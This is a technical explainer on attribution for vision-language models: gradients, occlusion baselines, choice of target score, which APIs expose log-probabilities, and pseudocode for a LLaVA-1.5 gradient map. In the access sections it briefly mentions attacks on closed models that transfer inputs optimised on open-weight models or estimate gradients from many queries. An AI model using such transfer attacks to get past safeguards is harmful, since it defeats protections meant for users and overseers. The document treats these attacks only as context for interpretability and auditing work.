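# Gradient-based attribution in open-weight vision-language models, and attribution without a backward pass

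## What attribution, gradients and vision-language models are

Attribution, in machine learning, means working out how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. When the input is a photograph and a question, the result is usually a heat map over the photograph, often with a score for each word of the question. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text together, and most write their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some VLMs are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. With these models, a researcher can differentiate the answer's score with respect to every pixel. Together, these derivatives form the gradient, which is the starting point for a large family of attribution methods. Most commercial interfaces give no access to derivatives, so attribution there has to work from whatever the interface returns.

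Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features from attribution to training data and to a model's internal components. They argue that all three rely on the same few techniques. When a model outputs the word "red", attribution to the input identifies what in the picture and prompt led to that word, while attribution to training data traces where the model learned to use it.

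### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone gives a VLM a photo of a red mug on a desk and asks "What colour is the mug?", and the model answers "red". The path from photo to answer is easiest to follow in LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was built from a vision encoder, a language model and a small network called the projector, which connects the two. LLaVA-1.5 is old for the field, but interpretability researchers were still studying it in 2026 because its layout is so simple.

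*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how software first pads the photo to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image consists of 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 24 rows of 24. A 4:3 landscape photo fills only 18 of those rows. The other six rows, or 144 patches, contain only padding, so high values along an edge of an attribution map may fall on padding rather than on the photo.

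The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, mixing in information from every other patch through attention, the operation a transformer network uses to combine the vectors at different positions. The vector at the mug's handle also contains some information about the desk behind it, so a score for that vector is not exactly a score for the pixels in that patch.

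The projector then maps each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix multiplication for this, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the new width as 4,096 for the version with 7 billion parameters, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a configuration with a width of 5,120. The projector outputs 576 visual tokens, one per patch, in the same format as word vectors.

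The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence. Each position can draw only on the positions before it. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the visual tokens therefore go through the language model in the same way whatever the question is, and the question makes a difference only at the text positions that follow. At the last position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If "red" has the highest probability, the model outputs it, appends it to the sequence and computes the next token in the same way. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write the probability of a whole response y of n tokens, given an image I and a prompt q, as a product:

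p(y | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | I, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Newer models depart from this layout in ways that affect attribution. InternVL3.5 cuts a large photo into tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so the mug appears in the sequence at least twice. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. It also adds visual features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so blanking out a visual token at the language model's input does not remove the features added in those layers.

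A few models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) computes each visual token directly from a patch of 48 by 48 pixels and its position, with one large matrix multiplication. Each visual token therefore corresponds to its own pixels when it enters the language model, and information from different patches mixes later. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work in such designs. They also note that most current models keep a pretrained encoder.

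### The number to explain

Attribution by gradients needs a single number to differentiate, called the target score. For the mug, the natural choice is the log-probability of "red" given the photo and the question. For a longer answer, the score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, because taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum.

Liu and colleagues show a model that replies "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" to one prompt and "Yellow" when the same question comes with a request for a single word or phrase. In the reply "The mug is red", the first three words mostly follow from the question, and only the last depends on the colour of the mug. To explain the colour, one can feed the model "The mug is" and read the log-probability of "red" at the next position. Feeding the model a fixed answer and reading the probability it gives to each token is called teacher forcing.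 It keeps the answer constant while the image changes. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) advise users of *Interpreto*, a software library for attribution in language models, to generate the answer first and then pass it in as the target. The exact spelling matters because "Red" and "red" are different tokens with different probabilities.

The target can also be the raw logit, which Poché and colleagues use by default because softmax makes each option's probability depend on all the others. A patch that makes "orange" less likely raises the probability of "red" without changing the logit for "red". A map of the log-probability therefore includes evidence against the other options, which the reader may not want.

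A forward pass computes the target score from the input. A backward pass starts from the score and works back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. One backward pass yields the derivatives of the score with respect to all 338,688 input numbers. An attribution map condenses values like these into one score per pixel, patch, region or token. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, with red for features that raise the target score and blue for those that lower it. Some methods keep only the magnitude and lose that distinction.

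Another way to score part of the photo, without a backward pass, is to cover it, run the model again and subtract the answer's new log-probability from the original. In an invented example, the probability of "red" is 0.90 for the full photo and 0.05 with the mug covered. The log-probability falls from −0.11 to −3.00, so the mug gets a score of 2.89. If covering a blue notebook raises the probability to 0.93, the notebook gets a small negative score.

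The covering material is the baseline, the input that stands for missing information, and no choice of baseline is neutral. Black is a colour too, and a model that sees a black shape on the desk may well answer "black". An array of zeros often represents a dull grey, because many models first subtract an average colour from the pixels. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) warns that covered regions can create visual artefacts and mentions filling them in with a generative model as a remedy. Schaumlöffel and colleagues work further inside the model, replacing visual tokens with an average visual token computed over a large set of images. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists two common ways of removing a feature besides using a fixed reference value. Both average over values the feature might have had, either its values in general or those that fit the rest of the input.

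### Small changes and removals

A derivative gives the effect of a tiny change in an input, per unit of change. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for an investor's capital in ten years, given two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the investor has put 50,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, removing the first would reduce final capital by 52,500 dollars and removing the second by only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives measure local sensitivity while the losses measure the effect of removal relative to a baseline of zero.

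In a linear formula like this one, multiplying each derivative by its input gives the exact effect of removing that input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model in which removing a feature means setting it to zero, gradient times input and occlusion (covering one part at a time) both get the best possible score on the deletion test. This test removes features in order of attribution and tracks how the output changes.

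The shortcut fails for neural networks because they are not linear. For example, f = x₁² + 4x₂ equals 21 when both inputs are 3, and its derivatives there are 6 and 4. The table shows how much f drops when one input shrinks and the other stays at 3.

| Amount taken off one input | Drop in f if x₁ shrinks | Drop in f if x₂ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0599 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
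| 3 (full removal) | 9 | 12 |

For small steps x₁ matters more, at a step of 2 they tie, and for full removal x₂ matters more. Gradient times input gives 18 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, so it still ranks x₁ first. Ancona and colleagues write out the identity that connects the top row to the bottom one: the effect of removing an input equals its value times the average derivative between zero and that value. For x₁, the value is 3 and the derivative rises from 0 to 6, averaging 3, so the effect of removing it is 3 × 3 = 9.

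So gradient methods and perturbation methods (those that alter the input and run the model again) measure related quantities at different step sizes. Zhang and colleagues report that eight well-known methods of both kinds fit a simple model to the network near the input, and differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the fit. For the mug, the derivative at a pixel measures how the score for "red" would respond if that pixel became very slightly redder, a change too small to make the mug any other colour. When the model is almost certain, the derivatives can be close to zero even on the mug, a problem known as saturation.

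The measured effect of removing part of an image also depends on what else is removed at the same time. If a red mug covers 40 patches and one of them turns grey, 39 red ones remain and the answer will hardly change. Every patch of the mug could then score near zero even though the answer depends on the mug as a whole. Ancona and colleagues found something like this with an image classifier, where the map concentrated on the main subject only when the grey squares were large. InternVL3.5, which receives a picture as both a thumbnail and tiles, gives a clearer example. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked the model to list the objects in a picture and counted how often it named a given one. Blanking that object's tokens lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points when done only in the thumbnail, by 6.6 when done only in the tiles, and by 50.1 when done in both.

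The practical difference is the amount of computation. After the original forward pass, covering 576 patches one by one takes 576 more forward passes, while the plain gradient takes one backward pass. The gap narrows with more elaborate methods. For text models, Poché and colleagues put the typical requirement at 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations.

Both approaches developed through work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to see which parts mattered to the classification, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took the derivative of the class score with respect to the image, kept its magnitude at each pixel and called the result a saliency map.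 They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique in 2010.

### Where a person would look, and what the model writes

An attribution map is good only if it matches what the model relied on, a property usually called faithfulness. A faithful map can still be implausible, because the model may not use the part of the photo that a person would. A person would outline the mug to show its colour, so a map that highlights the mug looks convincing whether or not the model relied on it. If the model took the colour from a red coaster instead, a faithful map highlights the coaster and looks wrong.

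Models differ in how an object's surroundings affect them. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, had two VLMs pick an object's name from eight options, once with the object in its full scene and once with it against plain grey. LLaVA-1.5 scored 62 per cent with the scene and 71 without it, while InternVL3.5 scored 91 with it and 76 without. A person's outline of the object would be the same for both models, so it could not reveal this difference.

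An object's outline is still often a decent guess at which visual tokens the model needs. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blanked the tokens that overlapped an object, about 8 per cent of all visual tokens, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 named the object in 19 per cent of cases, down from 58. Blanking the same share of tokens at random left the figure at 57 per cent. Blanking the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients, a refinement of the plain gradient, left it at 44 per cent, so in this experiment the outline was a better guide to what the model needed. However, the sample favours the outline, because the researchers kept only pictures in which the models stopped reporting the object once software had painted it out. They did this to exclude answers that the models had guessed from context.

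One can also ask the model why it answered "red". It may reply that it looked at the mug, but the same next-token process generates that reply, which is not a record of the computation that produced "red". Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is different because later tokens draw on it, so part of the image's influence on "red" may pass through an earlier sentence about a red mug. In one example, Yuan and colleagues judged an officer's cap to be the key evidence. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when they scored only the image's direct influence on the output, and second when they added up all the routes through the written reasoning. Because they identified the key evidence from their own reading of the picture, the better rank shows agreement with a person. Only an intervention on the model can show whether it relied on the cap.

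## Finding out what access a model allows

A gradient map of the red mug needs derivatives, and an occlusion map needs a score that changes when part of the photo is hidden. Whether a user can get the derivatives or the score depends on who runs the model and what software they use. Five levels of access matter for attribution.

The fullest access is a copy of the weights running in a framework with automatic differentiation, such as PyTorch. The framework records the operations of the forward pass and then runs the backward pass through that record. Methods that need less access also work with this setup.

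Some users can inspect a model's internals but cannot run a backward pass. Serving engines, which answer many requests at high speed, usually support only the forward pass, as do most formats that compile or compress a model for a particular device. A machine may also lack the memory for a backward pass. These users may still be able to read attention weights and internal vectors, or replace a visual token and measure how the answer changes.

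A user can detect even a small effect, such as that of covering the blue notebook, through an interface that hides the model's internals but returns log-probabilities for its answer. If the interface returns only the answer text, the user can see only whether the answer changed and would miss the notebook's effect.

The remaining level is remote access to internals. Another organisation keeps the weights, runs the user's code on the model and sends back the results, which may include gradients.

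### How the levels relate to audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar scale for outside auditors of AI systems. Black-box access lets auditors submit inputs and study outputs, such as answer text. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access includes weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. "De facto white-box" access, the most complete form of remote access, lets auditors run any procedure on a model but not copy its parameters.

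Their scale describes what an auditor has permission to do. Someone making an attribution map also needs to know what the software and hardware can do, because a person who has downloaded a compressed model has every permission but may still be unable to compute a gradient.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box techniques can attribute a decision to parts of the input only by changing the input and comparing outputs, and that the results are often misleading. They also note that many attacks on closed models use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients, which white-box access would provide exactly. For LLaVA-1.5, changing each input value slightly, one at a time, would take 338,688 extra forward passes to approximate the gradient that one backward pass computes.

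Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because evidence from queries clearly comes from the system being audited. This matters when the question is about a product, because sending it a photo with the mug covered tests everything the customer uses, including the resizing of the image and any safety filter. But an outsider cannot study the filter and the model separately, as Casper and colleagues mention. If covering a region triggers a refusal, the region may have mattered only to the filter.

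### Open weights that are hard to differentiate

The largest Qwen3-VL model is open-weight, but few people can run it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Qwen3-VL* that its files total 471 gigabytes and that it would not run on his 64-gigabyte Mac. Six 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics cards would hold the weights with 9 gigabytes left over. That is too little for most backward passes, which also need the intermediate values from the forward pass.

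Later models are larger. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes two from early 2026 that accept images. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, and Qwen3.5 has 397 billion. The table compares them with smaller models at two bytes per parameter, the usual precision for research.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Memory for weights at two bytes each |
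|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (smaller version) | 7 billion | all | 14 GB |
| Gemma 4 (version without an encoder) | 12 billion | all | 24 GB |
| Qwen3-VL (largest version) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 470 GB |
| Qwen3.5 (largest version) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 794 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB |

The three largest are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. This saves computation but does little to reduce memory use, because different tokens use different experts and a photo produces hundreds of tokens.

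Compression makes a model smaller. Raschka reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, a text model with 80 billion parameters, takes up about 48 gigabytes in Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. That is roughly five bits per parameter, compared with sixteen in the two-byte format. But Ollama is built to generate text and has no backward pass. Some other libraries can pass gradients through compressed weights to the input, because the weights themselves need no derivatives. Even then, the attribution map describes the compressed copy, whose answers can differ from the original's.

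For most users, the practical choice is a smaller model. Willison lists versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version take up about 14 gigabytes. An attribution map made with a smaller version explains that version and may be wrong about the larger ones. Models in the same family don't always have open weights. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which has a trillion parameters, only through an interface.

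### Running code on someone else's copy

NNsight is a Python package for reading and changing the internal values of PyTorch models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large, preloaded models shared by many users. The user writes code that specifies which values to read, change or differentiate. NNsight turns this code into a graph of operations, which NDIF executes on the shared model. The same code can run on a local machine, so a researcher can debug an attribution method on a small model before running it on a large one.

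NNsight gives access to gradients as well as activations, so in principle this solves the problem of the 471-gigabyte download, but finding a suitable model is difficult. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed three text models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and one image generator, none of which can answer questions about a photo. The sign-up page, where NDIF offers free keys, mentions Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models and links to a status page for the full list. NDIF also deploys models on demand, so a researcher who needs a particular VLM can check the status page and, if it isn't listed, try requesting it.

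Developers of closed models could offer something similar. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors receive a mock model, write their tests on it and submit the code to run on the real one. The nearest commercial example they gave in 2024 was OpenAI's interface for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which runs an algorithm on the parameters without revealing them. It doesn't help with attribution because the customer gets a modified model but never sees a gradient. One obstacle to giving more access is that some internal values, such as the products of weights and activations, could allow a recipient to reconstruct the parameters.

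### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends on the model and on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons in text before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the parameters for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with no exception for "none".

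OpenAI's strongest models return no log-probabilities, and the others return them only with reasoning switched off. An attribution map made from those log-probabilities explains the answer the model gives without reasoning. With reasoning on, the model may use the photo differently, as when the officer's cap affected the answer mainly through the written reasoning.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and later withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, could return them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. They worked for a time on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Then, according to a developer's post in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the same requests began to fail with a message that the model did not support them. In *Missing logprobs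 support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum, online by August 2026, was that this was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

The reply does not cover Gemini 4, so users of that model have to send a request to find out. Access also depends on the interface. A post titled *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* describes a newer Google interface whose settings lack the older one's log-probability fields.

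Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability parameters as "Ignored" and notes that most unsupported fields produce no error, so a request for log-probabilities succeeds but returns none. The layer also omits the model's reasoning, which is on by default in Claude 5 models, so the photo may influence the answer partly through text the user never sees.

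### Probabilities from decision services

OpenAI and Google now also sell services that score answers the customer supplies. OpenAI released its Decisions API in public beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October. The customer sends text or images with a question and its allowed answers, and the service returns the probability that a condition is true, a choice among options, or a rating on a rubric (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Willison (2026) sent it a photo of two pelicans and asked whether the photo contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0 (*llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*).

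One could attribute an answer by asking whether the mug in a photo is red, then covering a region of the photo and asking again. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that a request can hold 400 questions and that individual questions can include images. Two requests might then be enough to test a photo with each of its 576 patches covered in turn, if the limits on total input allow it.

The probabilities may be too coarse for this. *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by Willison that OpenAI's service answers yes-or-no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0, while Google's returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05 in a test on a video. A score that stays at 1.0 until the answer flips gives the user no more information than the answer text would. The evidence is thin and concerns only yes-or-no questions. A manager at Box, one of OpenAI's customers, describes sending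 "lower-confidence cases" to human reviewers after the service has chosen a route for a document, so choices among options may come with finer scores.

Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise Google's service as calibrated, meaning that statements it scores at 0.9 should be true about nine times in ten. A calibrated score can still rest on the wrong part of a photo, because calibration concerns only how often the answers are right. The service runs on a separate model, Gemini Decision 1, which *The Gemini Decisions API Scores Options Instead of Writing Text* (2026) describes as new. A map based on its scores explains that model and may not apply to the Gemini models that write text. OpenAI built its service with GPT-6 Luna, but asking Luna to judge "the mug is red" is a different task from asking it to name the colour.

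### Which methods each level supports

A user who has only a closed model's answer text can still compute gradients on an open-weight model instead. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were inputs that researchers had optimised on an open model and then sent to the closed one. An attacker finds out immediately whether such an input works, but a user with an attribution map from an open model has to cover the highlighted regions and query the closed model to find out whether they matter there.

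| Access | Audit level | What the user can measure | Usable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with automatic differentiation | White-box | Derivatives, internal values, the probability of any answer | Gradient methods, gradients combined with attention, relevance propagation, all forward-only methods |
| Weights or activations, no backward pass | Grey-box in practice | Internal values and usually the probability of any answer | Attention and activation maps, replacing visual tokens, covering regions |
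| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Probabilities of generated tokens, often with a few alternatives | Covering regions and tracking the score |
| Answer text | Black-box | Whether the answer changes, and how often | Covering regions and counting changed answers; maps from a stand-in model, checked on the target |
| Remote internals | De facto white-box at best | Whatever the service allows the user's code to compute | Up to the full range, for hosted models only |

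### Testing an unfamiliar endpoint

When the model's weights are available, locally or remotely, a quick test of gradient access is to request the derivative of the logit for "red" with respect to one visual token. An interface that returns only results needs more testing, because documentation goes out of date and some settings fail without an error. The following steps use the photo of the red mug.

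1. Fix the model version and write down the date. Some names, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", point to a model that the company replaces regularly. Even a stable name can hide a change: on 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so maps from before and after that day may differ.

2. Ask for a one-word answer with log-probabilities switched on, and look for the numbers in the response. A success code proves nothing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four OpenAI models and found that setting only the number of alternatives produced a success code and no log-probabilities. Adding a second field to the request made them appear.

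3. Raise the number of alternatives until the request fails. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, part of a specification for model interfaces, defines this setting as the number of most likely tokens to return at each position. In the same developer's test, GPT-5.1 returned five, while GPT-5.2 gave a server error at two. The length of the list matters because "red" may drop off it when the mug is covered, just when its score is most informative.

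4. Find out whether the endpoint scores a supplied answer. Send the question together with an answer the model would not choose, such as "green", and look for a log-probability for "green" itself. If it is there, teacher forcing works and the user can score any answer. If the response has values only for new tokens after "green", the endpoint scores only what it generates, and the user can read the score for "red" only when the model writes that word or lists it as an alternative. Serving engines for open-weight models are often more helpful here. vLLM, for instance, has an option called prompt_logprobs for scoring the tokens of the input.

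5. Send the identical request ten times and note the spread. An effect smaller than the spread is indistinguishable from noise in a single comparison. Repetition is especially important where the usual controls are missing: GPT-6.2 models do not accept a temperature setting, which elsewhere can reduce randomness, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the random seed.

6. Cover the mug, then the whole photo, then swap in a photo of a blue mug. If the answer is "red" every time, the image may not be reaching the model, or the model may be guessing from the question. Check as well whether the user can control the resolution. Anthropic's layer ignores the image-detail setting, so the service's own resizing may blur the edges of a small covered patch.

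7. Count the calls before starting. Covering 576 patches with five repeats each takes 2,880 requests, plus those for the uncovered photo. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user reported hitting a daily limit on log-probability requests after three calls.

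## Obtaining a gradient from the answer back to the image

Computing a gradient map of the mug photo with LLaVA-1.5 in PyTorch takes two runs of the model and one backward pass. The first run generates the answer. The second takes that answer as fixed input text and records the operations that the backward pass will retrace.

```
answer_ids = generate(photo, question)     # greedy, gradients off
ids = question_ids + answer_ids            # reuse these exact tokens
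k = position of "red" in ids

freeze all weights
pixels = preprocess(photo)                 # 3 x 336 x 336 numbers
mark pixels as differentiable

logits = model(ids, pixels)                # teacher-forced forward pass
score = log_softmax(logits[k - 1])["red"]
grad = derivative of score w.r.t. pixels   # backward pass

patch_scores = condense grad to 24 x 24
map = undo padding and resizing of patch_scores
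```

Generation is a separate step because choosing a token is discrete and has no useful derivative. The logits at each position predict the next token, so the score for "red" at position k comes from the logits at position k − 1. It is easy to use position k by mistake, which gives a score for whatever follows "red" and a map that may look just as convincing. The gradient still reaches the pixels when the weights are frozen, because the backward pass treats the weights as constants.

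The log-probability of "red" should be nearly the same in both runs. *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the documentation for the PyTorch attribution library Captum, warns that scoring a whole answer in one pass can give slightly different logits from generating it token by token. A large gap means the second run received a different prompt or image.

Mapping the result back to the photo takes only geometry. Suppose the photo measures 1,200 by 900 pixels. Padding adds 150 rows above and 150 below, and each of the 24 patches along a side spans 50 pixels of the padded square. The patch in column 5 and row 10, counting from zero, covers pixels 250 to 300 across and 350 to 400 down in the original photo. These coordinates are correct only if the software pads the photo. Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, the manual for the most common implementation, says that users must set do_pad to match the logits of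 the original code. Without it, the processor crops the photo to its middle 900 columns, and the same patch covers a different area.

### Which score to differentiate

The log-probability and the logit of "red" can rank the same patches differently. If z stands for a logit and p for a probability, then a small change in the input gives

change in log p(red) = change in z(red) − Σ p(j) × change in z(j)

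where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, including "red". In an invented example, the model gives "red" a probability of 0.90, "orange" 0.08 and everything else 0.02. Brightening patch A, which shows warm light on the mug, raises the logits of both colours. Brightening patch B raises "red" and lowers "orange". The other logits stay where they are.

| Change per unit of brightening | Patch A | Patch B |
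|---|---|---|
| Logit of "red" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit of "orange" | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Log-probability of "red" | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| Logit of "red" minus logit of "orange" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The logit ranks patch A first, while the other two scores rank patch B first. The log-probability values are also small, because when "red" has a probability of 0.90, the softmax's normalising term cancels most of the change in its logit. At 0.999 almost nothing would remain, which is one source of the saturation mentioned earlier. The difference between two logits avoids this. It exactly equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since the normalising term drops out, and it shows more specifically why the answer is "red" rather than "orange". However, the user has to choose the alternative, and a different choice gives a different map.

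For a single token, the probability and the log-probability give the same gradient map up to a constant factor, here 0.90. The maps differ in more than scale when the target covers several tokens. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the log-probability as much as a fall from 1 to 0.01, so the sum of log-probabilities can depend heavily on words that were already unlikely.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass covers a whole sentence, while separate maps for each word need one pass per word. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) computes the cross-entropy loss on only selected positions of the answer, also with one backward pass. Hugging Face's interface supports this through its labels argument, since the loss excludes every position labelled −100. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability, so unless the sign of its gradient is flipped, the map shows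 evidence for "red" as evidence against it.

Attribution needs more care when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If it wrote "there is a red mug on the desk" and then answered "red", teacher forcing holds the earlier sentence fixed. The gradient of the final "red" still reaches the image through the internal vectors at that sentence's positions, but it leaves out the image's effect on which words the model wrote. Yuan and colleagues included this effect for the officer's cap by adding up the routes through the reasoning. A simpler remedy is to include the "red" from the reasoning in the target.

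CLIP-type models match images with captions and don't generate an answer, so the target is the similarity between the image vector u and the text vector v, usually the cosine s = u·v / (|u||v|). Its derivative with respect to u is (v/|v| − s·u/|u|) / |u|, which the backward pass propagates to the pixels. As with the logits, subtracting the similarity for "a blue mug" from that for "a red mug" removes much of what the captions share. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) describes an alternative to gradients, which explains CLIP's matches by learning compressed internal representations that discard information irrelevant to the match.

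A CLIP map does not explain LLaVA's answer, even though LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's encoder. By default, LLaVA takes the patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, while CLIP computes its similarity from a single summary vector at the end of the encoder.

### Selecting the answer tokens that depend on the image

Many words in a model's answer have little to do with the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 identifies a painter. Shown the painting, the model answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Shown a fully blurred version, it named Van Gogh. The researchers then held the original answer fixed and compared each token's probability under the two images. The probabilities hardly changed for words such as "was" and "by", or for "ardo", "da", "V" and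 "inci", which are predictable once the first piece of the name is in place.

Their selection rule turns this comparison into a score for each token yₜ, where Ĩ is the blurred image:

LLRₜ = log p(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | Ĩ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. The rule keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold α, and the target score is the sum of their log-probabilities given the real image. The rule always drops the first token, whose probability often falls sharply under blurring because it sets the structure of the sentence. This would leave nothing of a one-word answer like "Red", so the rule only suits longer answers. Computing the ratios takes one extra forward pass, on the blurred image.

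Selecting tokens gives a modest gain over using the whole sentence. Xing and colleagues tested both targets on LLaVA-1.5 with an optimised mask, a map adjusted to score well when its regions are restored and removed. On MMStar, a set of questions meant to require the image, selecting tokens raised the insertion score from 0.906 to 0.953. This score is higher when restoring a map's top regions quickly brings the answer back. The deletion score, where lower is better, worsened slightly from 0.286 to 0.292. On CV-Bench the two targets nearly tied on both scores, and on MMVP selecting tokens did better on both. Choosing keywords with an ordinary text-tagging tool did about as well as selecting tokens on MMVP, but had worse insertion scores on the other datasets.

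The same ratio, summed over the answer, shows whether the answer depends on the image at all, so it is useful to compute before making any map. For 25.3 per cent of MMVP questions, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent. The same was true of only 3.3 per cent for Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders. When Xing and colleagues kept only questions on which every model clearly needed the image, between 34 and 47 per cent of each benchmark remained.

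*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) objects that two end points are not enough, because a token's probability can rise and then fall as regions of the image return one by one. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.30 when the whole photo is blurred. It climbs to 0.95 when the mug returns, then drops to 0.35 when an orange lamp beside it returns and makes "orange" more likely. The ratio compares only 0.35 with 0.30 and comes to 0.15, so the rule may well discard a token that the image affects strongly. The rule also discards tokens with a negative ratio, which occur when the full image makes a word less likely but the model writes it anyway.

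Their alternative ranks the regions, restores them in that order, and sums the differences between the token's probability at each step and its lowest value across the steps. If four steps give 0.60, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.35, the influence score is 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0 = 1.20. A token that stays at 0.98 throughout scores zero. However, the sum starts after the first region is restored, so a token whose probability depends on that region alone would also score zero. The score can't be computed until the regions are ranked, and the search that ranks N regions takes N(N + 1)/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. That is too much computation just to choose a target for a backward pass.

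In practice, the log-likelihood ratio is still a reasonable first filter. If it rejects a word that matters to the user, a few extra forward passes with the photo partly restored will show whether the word's probability changes at intermediate stages. Users can also choose a word by hand, such as "red" if they want to know about the colour.

### Pixels, patch embeddings or visual tokens

The backward pass can stop at any of several points on the way to the photo. In LLaVA-1.5, the main options are the pixels, the patch embeddings (the vectors the encoder's first layer makes from each patch, before attention mixes them) and the visual tokens.

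| Endpoint | Numbers to differentiate | Parts the backward pass crosses | What one position stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 338,688 | Language model, projector, encoder | Its own pixel |
| Patch embeddings | 589,824 | The same, except the encoder's first layer | Its own 14 by 14 patch |
| Visual tokens | 2,359,296 | Language model | A patch, plus information from other patches |

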